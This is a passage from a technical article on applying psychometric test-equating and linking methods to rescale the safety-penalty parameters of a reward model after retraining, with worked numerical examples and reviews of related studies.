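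The common-item design needs extra assumptions because neither group has taken all of the other's form. Different assumptions can give different conversions. In *Linear Equating Models for the Common-item Nonequivalent-Populations Design*, Kolen and Brennan show that Levine's method gives more weight to group differences than Tucker's, though both are standard.

With the data in hand, examiners choose how flexible the conversion should be. Kolen (2025), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology*, teaches three methods. Mean equating adds a constant to every score on the new form so that the averages agree. Linear equating also matches the spread, so a score x on form X becomes

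μ_Y + (σ_Y / σ_X)(x − μ_X)

on the scale of form Y, where μ and σ are each form's mean and standard deviation in the same population. If form X has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and form Y has 64 and 12, a score of 70 on X becomes 76. Equipercentile equating matches the whole distribution. It finds the share of people who score x or less on form X, then looks up the score on form Y that the same share reach or fall below. The resulting conversion can be a curve.

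A reward model corresponds to a test form, and the answers it scores correspond to examinees. Unlike people, answers don't tire or learn between tests, so two reward models can always score the same ones. Developers can therefore use the single-group design, the simplest of the three, with very little extra work. A reward model's anchors, which are prompts with fixed answers, work like examinees who take both forms.

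### The Rasch model and Bradley–Terry

Many testing programmes go beyond total scores and model each response. In the model that the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960, a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty δ correctly with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ))).

The Rasch model is the Bradley–Terry formula with a person on one side and a question on the other, where a correct answer counts as a win for the person. As with rewards, only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty does not change the probability of a correct answer. The main difference is that a Rasch analysis pairs people only with questions, whereas Bradley–Terry compares things of the same kind.

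Richer item response models multiply θ − δ by a discrimination α, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. Doubling all abilities and difficulties and halving every α gives the same probabilities, so the scale is arbitrary. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fix the scale by pulling the average ability to zero and its standard deviation to one. A retrained reward model with wider margins resembles a test with a larger α, which separates the same candidates more sharply.

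Because each analysis sets its own units, examiners need a way to link two of them. They commonly choose one of four methods:

- Mean–sigma linking compares the shared questions' difficulties in the two analyses. The ratio of their standard deviations gives the stretch, and the means then give the shift.
- Stocking–Lord linking, named after Martha Stocking and Frederic Lord, picks the stretch and shift that bring two curves as close together as possible. Each curve shows the expected total score on the shared questions at every level of ability.
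- Joint calibration fits the responses to both forms in a single analysis, which has only one scale.
- Fixed-parameter calibration keeps the old questions' values frozen and fits only the new ones. Quantargo's *fixedCalib*, a software manual page, restricts its version to groups whose abilities are distributed much as before.

Mean–sigma linking applies most directly to reward models, with margins in place of difficulties. A method based on Stocking–Lord would instead match predicted preference probabilities, which would reduce the influence of a few very large margins. Reducing their influence suits a ranking better than a penalty, because λ has to outweigh the margin itself, and the largest margins are often the ones that matter.

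Fixed-parameter calibration would mean training the new reward model to reproduce the old model's margins on the anchors. This could keep λ usable without conversion, but the new model would also reproduce the old one's mistakes on those prompts. The developer would need a second set of anchors to check the result, since the new model would have been trained on the first.

### Converting λ and β

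For two reward models, the procedure has five steps:

1. Keep a set of anchor prompts, each with two fixed answers, and keep the old reward model's weights.
2. Score both answers to each prompt with the old and new models, using the same template and length limit, and subtract to get two margins per anchor.
3. Divide the spread of the new margins by the spread of the old ones to get a.
4. Multiply λ and β by a.
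5. Repeat the measurement on anchors that played no part in step 3, separately for dangerous, borderline and ordinary prompts.

Step 2 uses margins because raw scores also contain the prompt offsets.

A margin of zero means that two answers are equally good, while a test score of zero has no such fixed meaning. Equal answers should stay equal after the conversion, so it should multiply margins by a constant without adding one. The natural measure of spread is then the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared margin, because it doesn't depend on which answer comes first in each subtraction. The standard deviation does depend on that order, and it leaves out the average margin. If the anchors always subtract a refusal's score from an unsafe answer's, that average is the unsafe answers' lead over refusals, which the penalty has to overcome.

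In an invented example, the anchor margins have a spread of 1.50 under the old model and 2.10 under the new one, so *a* = 2.10/1.50 = 1.4. Multiplying by *a* raises λ from 3.0 to 4.2 and β from 0.5 to 0.7. In the earlier dangerous request, the unsafe answer's lead over the refusal grows from 2.0 to 2.8. With the old settings, the exponent would be (2.8 − 3.0)/0.5 = −0.4, and the trained model would comply about 14% of the time. With the new settings, the exponent is (2.8 − 4.2)/0.7 = −2, the same as before the retrain, and compliance stays near 3%.

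If the developer also retrains the cost model, its scores need their own anchors and their own factor.

### Why ordinary regression gives the wrong factor

A developer might plot the old margins against the new ones and fit a regression line, which is the usual way to relate two sets of numbers. Suppose the margins in the example have a correlation ρ of 0.8. Regressing old on new gives a slope of

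0.8 × 1.50 / 2.10 = 0.571,

so each new point seems to be worth 0.571 old points, and λ should become 3.0/0.571 = 5.25. Regressing new on old gives a slope of 0.8 × 2.10/1.50 = 1.12, and λ becomes 3.36. The same data have given two very different penalties, one on either side of 4.2.

The table applies each factor to the dangerous request and to the question about medicine doses, where the helpful answer led by 1.5 and had a violation of 0.3. Both leads are now 1.4 times as large. Before the retrain, training multiplied the odds of the unsafe answer by 0.14 and the odds of the helpful medical answer by 3.3.

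| Method | a | New λ | New β | Factor on the odds of the unsafe answer | Factor on the odds of the helpful medical answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conversion | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 11.0 |
| Regression of new on old | 1.12 | 3.36 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 7.0 |
| Ratio of spreads | 1.40 | 4.20 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 3.3 |
| Regression of old on new | 1.75 | 5.25 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 1.8 |

Regression gives the best prediction of one score from another. When the scores agree imperfectly, an extreme score on one is partly luck, so the best prediction for the other is less extreme. This is useful for forecasting a single margin, but it shrinks the whole scale. According to Moses, psychologists were already recommending the linear method over regression for comparing test forms in 1922, and symmetry later became a formal requirement. Symmetry means that converting a score from X to Y and back returns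 the original score.

The shrinkage also builds up. Suppose a team retrains three times, the scale never really changes, and each pair of successive models has a correlation of 0.8. Regressing old on new would multiply λ by 1.25 each time, nearly doubling it over the three retrainings. The ratio of spreads would stay near one. If the team uses the same anchors throughout, the ratios between successive models also multiply to exactly the ratio between the last model and the first, because the intermediate spreads cancel.

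A drawback of symmetry is that the ratio can be computed even when the two sets of scores are unrelated. Moses cites the warning that one can align the scales of two sets of random numbers, and the aligned scores would still predict nothing. A developer should therefore report the correlation along with *a*, because a low correlation is a sign that the two models rank the answers differently.

### How many anchors

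If the margins are roughly normal with an average near zero, the relative standard error of a is about

√((1 − ρ²) / n)

for n anchors. With a correlation of 0.8 and 200 anchors this is √(0.36/200), or 4%. The converted λ of 4.2 then has a 95% range from about 3.9 to 4.6. An error of one standard error in the unfavourable direction would raise compliance with the dangerous request from 3.3% to 3.8%.

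The error stays small because both models score the same anchors. If each model scored its own random sample, the correlation would not reduce the error, which would be √(1/n), or 7% for 200 prompts per model. Each model would then need about 560 prompts to match the precision of 200 shared anchors. Closely related models need fewer anchors, since 200 anchors give an error of 2% at a correlation of 0.95.

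A standard error of 4% is small enough to correct for a switch of loss function that stretches margins by half. But the 8% difference between seeds in Lin and colleagues' reward models is only about two standard errors, so it would be barely detectable with 200 anchors at a correlation of 0.8. The standard error is larger if margins have heavier tails than a normal distribution. A developer can estimate its actual size by resampling the anchors with replacement many times and recomputing a each time.

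Testing programmes usually ignore discrepancies smaller than half a reported score point, since rounding would hide most of them. A penalty has no reported score, so its developer would have to set a tolerance in terms of behaviour, such as a shift of half a percentage point in compliance on dangerous prompts.

### Where reward models fall short of equating

Equating is the strictest kind of linking. Moses lists six requirements: the forms must measure the same thing, under the same conditions, with equal and high reliability; it must not matter to examinees which form they take; and the conversion must be symmetric and the same in every population. He describes these as ideals that real tests rarely meet in full. For reward models, using the ratio of spreads can satisfy symmetry and using the same template can satisfy equal conditions, but the other requirements are harder to meet.

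Retraining often changes what the reward measures. If the old annotators judged only helpfulness and the new ones also marked down dangerous answers, the new reward already contains part of the safety penalty. Multiplying λ by a would then penalize the same violation twice. *Module 10 Linking and Equating II IRT Methods* (2025), another teaching text, states that no equating procedure works adequately for tests that differ markedly in content, difficulty or reliability. The developer can still compute a, but it only matches the spreads of the two rewards, so the developer needs to choose the penalty again.

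Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that would reappear if one repeated the measurement. For reward models, a reasonable estimate is the correlation between the margins of two seeds trained with the same recipe. When reliabilities differ, part of the change in spread is a change in noise. Moses gives the formula for converting the underlying true scores, in which each standard deviation is multiplied by the square root of its reliability. Suppose the old model in the example has a reliability of 0.7 and the new one 0.9. The factor for the true scores is

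1.4 × √(0.9 / 0.7) = 1.59,

and λ becomes 4.8 instead of 4.2. If both models measure the same thing, these reliabilities imply a correlation of 0.79, almost the same as in the example, so the correlation alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

The choice between 4.2 and 4.8 depends on what the penalty has to outweigh. A language model in training responds to the whole margin, including the reward model's errors, and training shifts it towards answers that those errors favour, which is a reason to use the plain ratio. A developer who wants the penalty to equal the same amount of real quality as before would use the adjusted ratio. If the two values differ a lot, short training runs with each would show which better preserves the old behaviour.

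For safety, the most important requirement is probably that a conversion hold in every population. *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) points out that conversions between tests that aren't equatable can differ between groups of examinees, and proposes root-mean-square measures of the difference. For reward models, kinds of prompt take the place of groups of examinees.

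Suppose 80% of the anchors are ordinary prompts, whose margins stretch by a factor of 1.35, and 20% are dangerous ones, whose margins stretch by 1.60. If both groups had the same initial spread, the overall stretch factor is 1.40. The root-mean-square difference between the group stretch factors and the overall one is only 0.10, or 7%, but the unsafe answer's lead is now 3.2. With λ at 4.2 and β at 0.7, that answer's factor is 0.24 instead of 0.14, and compliance rises from 3.3% to 5.7%. Each group's stretch factor should therefore be listed separately in the results.

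If only 40 of the 200 anchors were dangerous, the standard error of that group's factor would be 9 or 10%, too large to distinguish 1.60 from 1.40 with confidence. A developer needs a few hundred anchors of each important kind, even if dangerous prompts are rare in practice.

### When the conversion is a curve

Equipercentile equating can handle small and large margins that stretch by different factors, but the converted margins may not add up. Test scores don't have this problem because they don't need to add up as margins do. In an earlier invented example, a lead of 1.0 became 1.6 and a lead of 2.0 became 2.4. Suppose answer A leads B by 1.0 and B leads C by 1.0 under the old model, so A leads C by 2.0. Converting each margin separately gives A a lead of 1.6 over B, B a lead of 1.6 over C, and A a lead of 2.4 over C. No set of rewards has these three margins, because the first two add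 up to 3.2.

The developer can avoid the contradiction by converting each answer's reward relative to a fixed reference answer, because every answer then gets a single converted score. The curve should convert from the new scale to the old one, so that λ and β can keep their old values. The curve will be least certain at the ends, where there are few anchors, and the method requires a reference score for every training prompt.

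Before adopting a curve, the developer has to be sure that the relationship between old and new margins is actually curved. To test this, the developer can sort anchors into bands by the average of the old margin and the new margin divided by a, then compute the stretch within each band. This treats both models alike and avoids a false curve caused by regression to the mean. Sorting by the old margin alone would produce that false curve even if the relationship were straight. In the example, anchors with an old margin of 3.0 have an average new margin of 3.36, a stretch of only 1.12, although the overall factor is 1.4.

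### Choosing anchors

Kolen and Brennan, in *Nonequivalent Groups*, advise making common items as similar as possible to the full test in content and statistical characteristics. Moses repeats a long-standing rule of thumb that there should be at least 20 common items, or 20% of the test. Reward models have no fixed length, so this rule has no direct counterpart for them, but the advice about similarity does. The anchors should resemble the prompts and answers that the penalty will act on during training.

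Anchors drawn only from ordinary traffic break this principle. They contain few unsafe answers, and almost none of the polished, high-scoring unsafe answers that training tends to produce. Moses reports that some of the most serious problems in equating come from estimating a conversion in one group and applying it to another. In a mild example from Lin and colleagues' edited answers, a factor that fitted ordinary pairs was off by up to 17% on the effect of some formatting changes. Dangerous anchors should therefore include answers from late in earlier training runs as well as from the starting model.

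The choice of anchor pairs can bias the factor, however. Suppose a developer keeps only pairs that the old model placed exactly 3.0 points apart, believing that large margins matter most. Some of those margins are large because the old model overrated one answer, and the new model won't repeat all of those errors. In the invented example, the expected ratio on these pairs would be about 1.20, and λ would be 3.6 instead of 4.2. Answers that training has tuned to the old reward model cause the same bias. It is safer to choose anchors by their content, or by the judgement of someone who hasn't seen either model's scores, and to take answers from several language models.

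Evidence from benchmark design also favours varied anchors. In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues compared two ways of choosing anchor questions for language model tests. One grouped questions by statistical properties and took a representative from each group. The other took the questions that best separated strong models from weak ones, which crowded the anchors into a narrow region and gave much larger errors.

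Public benchmarks are a convenient but risky source of anchor pairs. Land and Bikel used the responses of 114 models, including six reward models, to look for wrong labels in seven benchmarks. Of the items they flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2, agreed with the detected mislabels 78% of the time, while other reward models averaged 38%. Land and Bikel suggest that it may have been trained on the benchmark data, or that its developers tuned it too closely to the benchmark. A reward model trained on the anchors would probably give them wider margins than similar new pairs, so the developer would overestimate *a*. The developer can avoid this by using private anchors.

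### Ageing and screening

Even good anchors get worse with time. In testing, a question can leak or its topic can become more familiar, which makes the question easier without any change in ability. For reward models, anchors can leak into training data, a correct answer can become outdated, and a change in safety policy can turn an acceptable answer into a violation. The anchor answers also become less similar to those of current language models. The measured factor then moves away from the factor that applies in training, even if both reward models work as intended.

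Screening starts with a plot. Winsteps' *Equating and linking tests*, a guide to Rasch software, tells analysts to plot the shared questions' difficulties from one analysis against those from the other, and to check that they lie near a straight line parallel to the line of equality. For reward models, the line should pass through zero with slope a. The developer can then compute, for each anchor,

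new margin / a − old margin

and inspect the largest values. With a correlation of 0.8 and an old spread of 1.50, this difference has a standard deviation of about 0.95, so ordinary disagreement between models already moves a typical anchor by nearly a point. A cut-off of three standard deviations would flag anchors that moved by more than about 2.8 points.

A flagged anchor should be removed only for a reason found by reading its prompt and answers. If it is an outlier because an answer was cut off or a label was wrong, removing it improves the estimate. But it may be an outlier because the new reward model now ranks a dangerous answer above the others, while the old one marked that answer down. Removing that anchor would make the conversion look cleaner while hiding the change that the developer most needs to see. The results should report the value of a both with and without the removed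 anchors.

A team can replace ageing anchors by introducing new ones while the old ones are still in use and scoring both sets with the current reward model and its successor. The scale factors computed from the two sets should agree within their standard errors. Each complete change of anchors adds a new sampling error to the chain of conversions. If these errors are independent and 4% each, nine changes would produce a combined error of about 12%, so it is better to change a few anchors at a time.

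A team that kept no anchors might try to link the models through an outside measure, such as ratings from a separate AI judge. Vařejková, Martinková and Potužníková (2026), in *Sequential generalized kernel equating*, studied a similar problem in a national school-leaving examination. When exam forms share no questions, examiners link them using other information about the candidates, including scores on another test. If that other test has also changed form, it biases the conversion. In their simulations, equating the other test first reduced the bias, most clearly when it correlated strongly with the main test. If an AI judge changed version between the two sets of ratings, its ratings would also need to be equated first.

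### Larger margins in a better reward model

Equating treats a change in scale as a nuisance, but margins can also widen because the labels are more careful. If more careful labeling raises the unsafe answer's lead over the refusal from 2.0 to 3.2, whether λ should also increase depends on what the developer wants to hold constant.

A developer may have chosen λ to set how strong a preference must be to offset a given harm. A λ of 3.0 means that a full violation cancels a preference held at odds of about 20 to 1. A developer who wants to keep that trade-off should leave λ at 3.0 and accept that an answer preferred at odds of 24 to 1 now outweighs the violation. Few developers are likely to want this. More often they tried several values and kept the one that gave acceptable behaviour, and preserving that behaviour requires a λ of 4.8.

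Equating doesn't undo the improvement in the reward model, because converting λ and β doesn't change the new rankings or the relative sizes of the new margins. If the new model has learned to separate an accurate medical answer from a vague one, training still benefits. Equating also preserves any fault in the old penalty, so a λ that was too weak before the retrain will be too weak by the same proportion afterwards.

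The choice is harder when the improvement is mostly on one kind of prompt. If margins widen only on dangerous requests, a developer who wants to keep the same rate of unsafe answers should estimate *a* from dangerous anchors, while one who wants to keep the same willingness to answer medical questions should estimate it from medical anchors. With a single λ, the developer has to decide which behaviour may change.

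### Evidence from language model evaluation

Nobody appears to have published a test of equating between successive reward models. The closest use in reward design is *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), which applies item response theory to rewards based on rubrics, or lists of criteria. Compared with adding up rubric points, its method raised the share of reward variance between answers to the same prompt by a factor of 1.2 to 2.2. In groups of eight answers to medical questions, the share of tied pairs fell from 5.8% to 3.6%. These results show how well a single reward separates answers, not how well scores convert between two reward models. Fang and colleagues' quality thresholds are also called anchors, but they fix the scale within one reward model.

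Linking has a better record in language model evaluation, where changing benchmarks pose a similar problem. The simplest applications use the Rasch model to put questions and models on one scale. Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) estimates question difficulties this way, then gives each model questions suited to its ability, so fewer are needed. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) fits a curve for each benchmark because scores bunch together near 0 and 100%.

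Habba and colleagues tested fixed-parameter calibration on nearly 400 models from a public leaderboard. They added six benchmarks one at a time, estimating the values of each benchmark's anchor questions and then freezing them. With 100 anchors per benchmark, they predicted full scores to within two or three percentage points. The error stayed stable as they added benchmarks and was close to that of joint calibration, which refits everything at each step. The method's errors on the leaderboard were unstable with only 25 reference models and became reliable at about 100.

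The closest match to scoring the same answers with two reward models comes from Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*. They divided large benchmarks into as many as 50 sets of questions and analysed each set separately, so each had its own scale. Thousands of language models had answered all the questions, so the researchers could align the scales by matching the mean and spread of the same models' abilities across sets. They note that it is rarely practical to have people answer every set, because people get tired and learn from practice.

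They also tested how well an old calibration works for newer models. On a science benchmark, they estimated the questions' properties using models released before May 2024 and then tested later ones. The average error in estimated ability was 0.13 to 0.16, depending on the precision they required, compared with 0.08 to 0.12 when the test models came from the same period as the calibration models. The old calibration still worked, but less well. Reward model calibration would be expected to worsen in the same way if its anchors became less typical over time.

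Wang, Yu and Zhang's *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) comes closest to the safety setting, because one of its four scales measures how well models refuse harmful requests. They estimated the difficulty of 293 anchor prompts from the responses of nine language models, with 40 attempts per prompt, then repeated the analysis nine times, leaving out a different model each time. A typical prompt's difficulty moved by 0.12 in log-odds, the same unit as a Bradley–Terry margin, and one in twenty shifts exceeded 0.44. The estimated ability of the omitted model never moved by more than 0.03. Individual anchors can therefore be unstable while an average over a few hundred of them barely changes, which is encouraging for a factor computed from 200 or more.

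The scale was less dependable outside the range of the original nine models. A quick estimate from a selection of anchors differed from the estimate based on all of them by an average of 0.13 for new models inside that range and 0.74 for models outside it. The most extreme model, Falcon-H1R-7B, refused harmful requests far more reliably than any of the nine. Its quick estimate was 4.91 and its full estimate was 3.60, while the strongest of the nine had scored 1.05. When the researchers wrote about 50 harder prompts near its limit and added them to the full set, the estimate fell to 3.28. The equivalent for a safety penalty would be to add new anchors from the highest-scoring unsafe answers that the language model currently produces, and to measure the factor a in that range before relying on a value from milder cases.

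## Absolute labels collected alongside comparisons

Equating links two reward models after both exist, but a developer can also collect more information earlier, by asking annotators for more than which of two answers is better. Annotators can judge whether an answer is acceptable, rate it on a fixed scale, or grade how much better it is than the other. These labels refer to a standard outside the pair, so they can fix an offset or a unit that comparisons don't determine. If the standard stays the same from one reward model to the next, λ should be able to stay the same too.

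### The option to reject every answer

The smallest change adds one button to the annotator's screen. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let annotators reject all the answers on offer. They treat rejection as one more competitor, whose utility C(x) is the standard that an answer to prompt x has to meet. With the usual noise, annotators who see J answers with utilities u_1 to u_J choose answer i with probability

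P(i) = exp(u_i) / (exp(C) + exp(u_1) + … + exp(u_J)).

Dividing top and bottom by exp(C), and writing R_i for u_i − C, gives

P(i) = exp(R_i) / (1 + exp(R_1) + … + exp(R_J)).

The 1 in the denominator is the reject option's term, and it fixes the offset of the rewards. Adding a positive constant to every R_i increases all the other terms but not the 1, so the predicted rejection rate falls and no longer matches the data. Dividing P(i) by the probability of rejection gives exp(R_i), so R_i is the log-odds that annotators choose answer i over rejecting everything.

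With absolute labels, a reward of zero means the same thing on every prompt, which helps a penalty that applies below a threshold. Retraining can't shift all of one prompt's rewards by a constant without contradicting the labels. Scaling up the rewards doesn't change which responses fall below zero, though it can change which fall below −1. The labels don't help an ordinary penalty, because its effect depends only on differences between rewards, which are still measured in units of annotator noise.

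When annotators reject both answers, the developer doesn't learn which was better, and some annotators may reject both to avoid a hard choice. The zero point also depends on how many answers annotators see. Suppose the answers are near-copies that annotators accept or reject as a group, half the time each. With two copies, annotators choose each one 25% of the time and reject both 50% of the time, so R is log(0.25/0.5), or −0.69. With four copies, R is −1.39, though the answers are no worse. Rho and Lee acknowledge that their model doesn't suit closely related alternatives.

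The method was tested on a small simulated task. Gemma-3-270M, a model with 270 million parameters, was trained to write positive film reviews, and a sentiment classifier replaced human annotators. A text counted as acceptable if the classifier rated it more likely positive than not. The system accepted 104 unacceptable texts when it drew one sample per prompt, and 210 when it drew 32 and kept the one with the highest reward. Drawing two batches of 16 and requiring a higher reward for acceptance cut that number by 70%, to 63, but also cut the share of acceptable texts that were accepted from 95.4% to 65.7%.

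The system required a reward of at least 0.60 after the first batch and 0.75 after the second. With the same batches but a threshold of zero, it made 225 false acceptances. The improvement therefore came from raising the threshold above zero. The learned zero was too low a threshold for texts the system had picked for their high scores, which is the selection effect Eisenstein and colleagues measured. Rho and Lee didn't retrain the reward model to see whether the zero would move.

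### How cleaning the data moves the zero

Rho and Lee give a formula that shows how easily the zero could move. Let Q_i be the share of tasks in which annotators really choose answer i, and H_i its share in the training data, with Q_0 and H_0 for rejections. If the two sets of shares differ, training produces

R′_i = R_i + log(H_i / Q_i) − log(H_0 / Q_0).

Suppose annotators reject both answers in 20% of tasks and choose each answer in 40%. A cleaning step then discards half of the rejections. Each answer is now chosen four times as often as both are rejected, up from twice as often, so every reward rises by log 2, or 0.69. An unsafe answer that scored −0.5 now scores 0.19 and avoids a penalty that applies only below zero. The differences between rewards stay the same, so accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't reveal the shift.

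This error comes from selecting records by what the annotator chose. Adding more difficult prompts doesn't cause it in principle, because the model can attribute the extra rejections to the prompts. If the developer discards every rejection, H_0 is zero, the correction is infinite and the data no longer determine where zero lies on the reward scale. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), for example, offered annotators the option "Neither response is valid" and then excluded the records where they chose it from training.

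### Two quality thresholds

Fang and colleagues add threshold labels to their Gaussian reward model, which fix the reward scale's unit as well as its zero. The lower threshold is τ₁, the higher one is τ₂, and an answer's reward has mean r and standard deviation s.

Suppose a share q₁ of judgements place an answer above the lower threshold and a share q₂ place it above the higher one. The normal distribution converts each share into a number of standard deviations, z₁ and z₂, so that r − τ₁ = s·z₁ and r − τ₂ = s·z₂. Solving the pair gives

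s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

With thresholds at −1 and 1, an answer that clears the lower one 90% of the time and the higher one 40% of the time has z₁ = 1.28 and z₂ = −0.25. Its standard deviation is 2/1.53, or 1.30, and its mean is 0.67.

The distance between the thresholds is now the unit, and the model estimates annotator noise separately as s. More careful annotators should lower s and leave r unchanged. In theory, this design prevents better labels from stretching the margins by a factor of 1.6 and outweighing the penalty.

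Fang and colleagues tested it on four datasets that record disagreement: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, whose preferences come from ten reward models. None had threshold labels, so the team generated these labels with either a Skywork reward model or a DeepSeek-V4 language model acting as judge. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for reward models built on a one-billion-parameter Llama.

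| Training data | Bradley–Terry, soft labels | Gaussian | Gaussian with Skywork thresholds | Gaussian with DeepSeek-V4-Flash thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 58.6% |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 72.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 71.5% |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 70.3% |

The thresholds also made training with PPO more stable. Language models trained on the plain Gaussian reward soon got worse according to a separate, stronger reward model, while those trained with thresholds did not. Using half of the threshold labels kept most of the accuracy gain.

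Some of the improvement probably comes from a stronger teacher. The Skywork model that supplied the extra labels scored 93.1% on RewardBench, and none of the rival methods received labels from it. A Bradley–Terry model trained with the same extra labels would have been a useful control.

The source of the thresholds is a bigger problem for keeping λ fixed. Fang and colleagues set τ₁ and τ₂ to the 25th and 75th percentiles of the Skywork or DeepSeek scores, after subtracting the mean. Suppose a new version of the Skywork model ranks every answer as before but spreads its scores 1.6 times as widely. The same answers score above each threshold, so z₁ and z₂ don't change, but τ₁ and τ₂ are both 1.6 times as large. By the two equations, r and s are also 1.6 times as large, so the arbitrary scale of one reward model carries over to another.

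Fixing the thresholds at values such as −1 and 1 would stop this. The unit would still depend on which answers are in the training set, because the 75th percentile of a better set is harder to reach. Written definitions of poor and good would make the unit more stable, provided annotators apply them consistently.

The method tolerated random labelling errors in a simulation with 20 random seeds. Fang and colleagues changed up to 40% of the threshold labels at random, and the results got worse only gradually. But a judge that becomes stricter shifts labels in one direction. If a new judge places the example answer above the higher threshold 25% of the time instead of 40%, the answer's mean falls from 0.67 to 0.31 and its standard deviation from 1.30 to 1.02, even though the answer is the same.

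### Ratings on a fixed scale

Absolute labels can also be numerical ratings instead of yes-or-no judgments. In the HelpSteer2 project, annotators first rated each of two answers from one to five for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then marked one answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other. Wang and colleagues used these data to compare reward models trained on ratings with models trained on comparisons of the same answers.

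A model trained to predict helpfulness ratings scores answers in rating points, so a developer can express λ in the same units. A one-point lead means that annotators would rate one answer a point higher on average. With Llama-3.1-70B as the base, one such model scored 93.0% on RewardBench, compared with 91.5% for plain Bradley–Terry. On the Safety set, the scores were 94.6% and 90.5%.

The best results came from starting with the ratings model and then training it on comparisons, with each pair's loss multiplied by the strength of the preference. That raised the overall score to 93.7%, but nothing in the second stage keeps rewards on the rating scale, so they drift into units set by the comparisons. The weighting changes those units further. If labels on similar pairs split three to one, with the majority saying "much better" and the minority "slightly better", the weighted split is nine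 to one. The best-fitting margin is then log 9, or 2.2, instead of log 3, or 1.1. For a penalty, keeping the rating scale could be worth losing 0.7 points of accuracy. A developer could also keep the ratings loss during the second stage, which Wang and colleagues didn't try.

Even when rewards are measured in rating points, their spread can change from one reward model to another. A model that minimises squared error predicts an average rating for answers it can't tell apart, so a weaker model's predictions vary less. If a model explains 50% of the variance in ratings, its predictions have 0.71 times the ratings' standard deviation. A better model that explains 64% has 0.80 times, which increases the spread of the rewards by 13%. A predicted difference of one point between answers still corresponds to one rating point on average, but a fixed penalty is now smaller relative to the typical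 difference in reward.

Ratings are also coarse. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Comparisons capture these differences, but annotators disagree about how strong they are. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement on the raw preferences was only 0.489. Wang and colleagues raised it to 0.878 by keeping the three most similar judgements for each pair and dropping pairs that were disputed or nearly tied. Agreement on helpfulness ratings reached 0.791. Contested pairs keep margins small, so removing them probably widens the remaining margins.

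### Comparisons across prompts

Comparing answers to different prompts leaves only one free constant for the whole reward model, and one fixed reference answer can set it. The question put to annotators is harder to state, because they have to decide whether a refusal to one person is better than a poem for another. The guidelines need to define "better", for example by how well each answer serves its own prompt.

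Sun and colleagues argue that comparing answers to different prompts can also produce more accurate labels. Annotators make fewer mistakes when two answers differ a lot, and answers to different prompts tend to differ more than two samples from the same model on one prompt. Their proof assumes that answer quality within each prompt has a symmetric, single-peaked distribution, and that annotators' accuracy rises with the difference in quality and gradually levels off. In a worked example with normally distributed quality, doubling the spread of quality raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 77.8%.

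The experiments covered six language models and two datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. With 40,000 comparisons, cross-prompt pairs produced better reward models than same-prompt pairs. The advantage was largest when the two answers to each prompt were similar in quality. It mostly disappeared when the answers came from opposite ends of the quality range, but even then cross-prompt pairs did not appear to make the reward models worse.

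These runs used existing reward models as annotators. Such models usually learn from same-prompt pairs, so their offsets may be arbitrary, and a new model trained on their cross-prompt choices would copy those offsets. The results show that cross-prompt pairs help reproduce a given scoring function, but they do not show that people can reliably compare answers across prompts.

### Graded preferences with known margins

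Annotators' grades of preference strength look like direct evidence about the size of a margin. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, work out when they are. Their method trains the language model directly on comparisons and derives the reward from its probabilities, but the result about scale applies to any reward. For each comparison they define a score

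t = (lead − c) / q,

where c is a known margin for the stated strength and q is an unknown scale for the prompt. They ask when the values of t and c determine q.

Suppose annotators compare A with B, B with C, and A with C. The leads must add up, so the first two minus the third is zero. Combining the scores in the same way removes the leads:

t_AB + t_BC − t_AC = −(c_AB + c_BC − c_AC) / q.

If every known margin is 1 and the scores are 2, 0 and 4, the equation becomes −2 = −1/q, so q is 0.5. If the known margins are 1, 1 and 2, the right-hand side is zero for any q, so the scale is undetermined. In general, the margins determine the scale if and only if they can't be written as differences between fixed scores for the answers. An annotator whose grades add up perfectly, so that two steps of "slightly better" equal one step of "better", therefore provides no information about the scale.

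Real datasets almost never meet the condition. Most prompts have only one pair of answers, and comparing that pair once can't be enough, though comparing it twice can be if the known margins differ. Khorasani and colleagues found no qualifying prompts in HelpSteer2 and 12 among 22,756 in HelpSteer3. In 11 of the 12, the same pair appeared more than once with different labels. Even on those 12, annotators supply only a direction and a strength, whereas the theorem takes the scores t as given. The developer therefore has to decide what margin "slightly better" stands for. If new guidelines changed how annotators use that phrase, the chosen margin would be wrong and the unit would change.

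Khorasani and colleagues estimate q with a network that shares information across prompts. On 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained with this scale beat an ordinary baseline 65.3% of the time, compared with 56.6% when q was fixed at one. The learned scale seems useful for training, but it can't correct λ after a retrain, because the method forces the geometric mean of q over the training prompts to equal one, which removes any factor common to all of them.

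They also checked whether strength labels carry information. They set aside one annotator's judgement of a pair and kept only cases where the others all preferred the same answer. When the others' average strength rating was low, the remaining annotator agreed with them 96.4% of the time. At medium and high strength, agreement was 100%. Stronger labels mark clearer preferences, but these figures don't show that the grades are evenly spaced, which a margin in reward points requires.

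### A safety score that takes the policy as input

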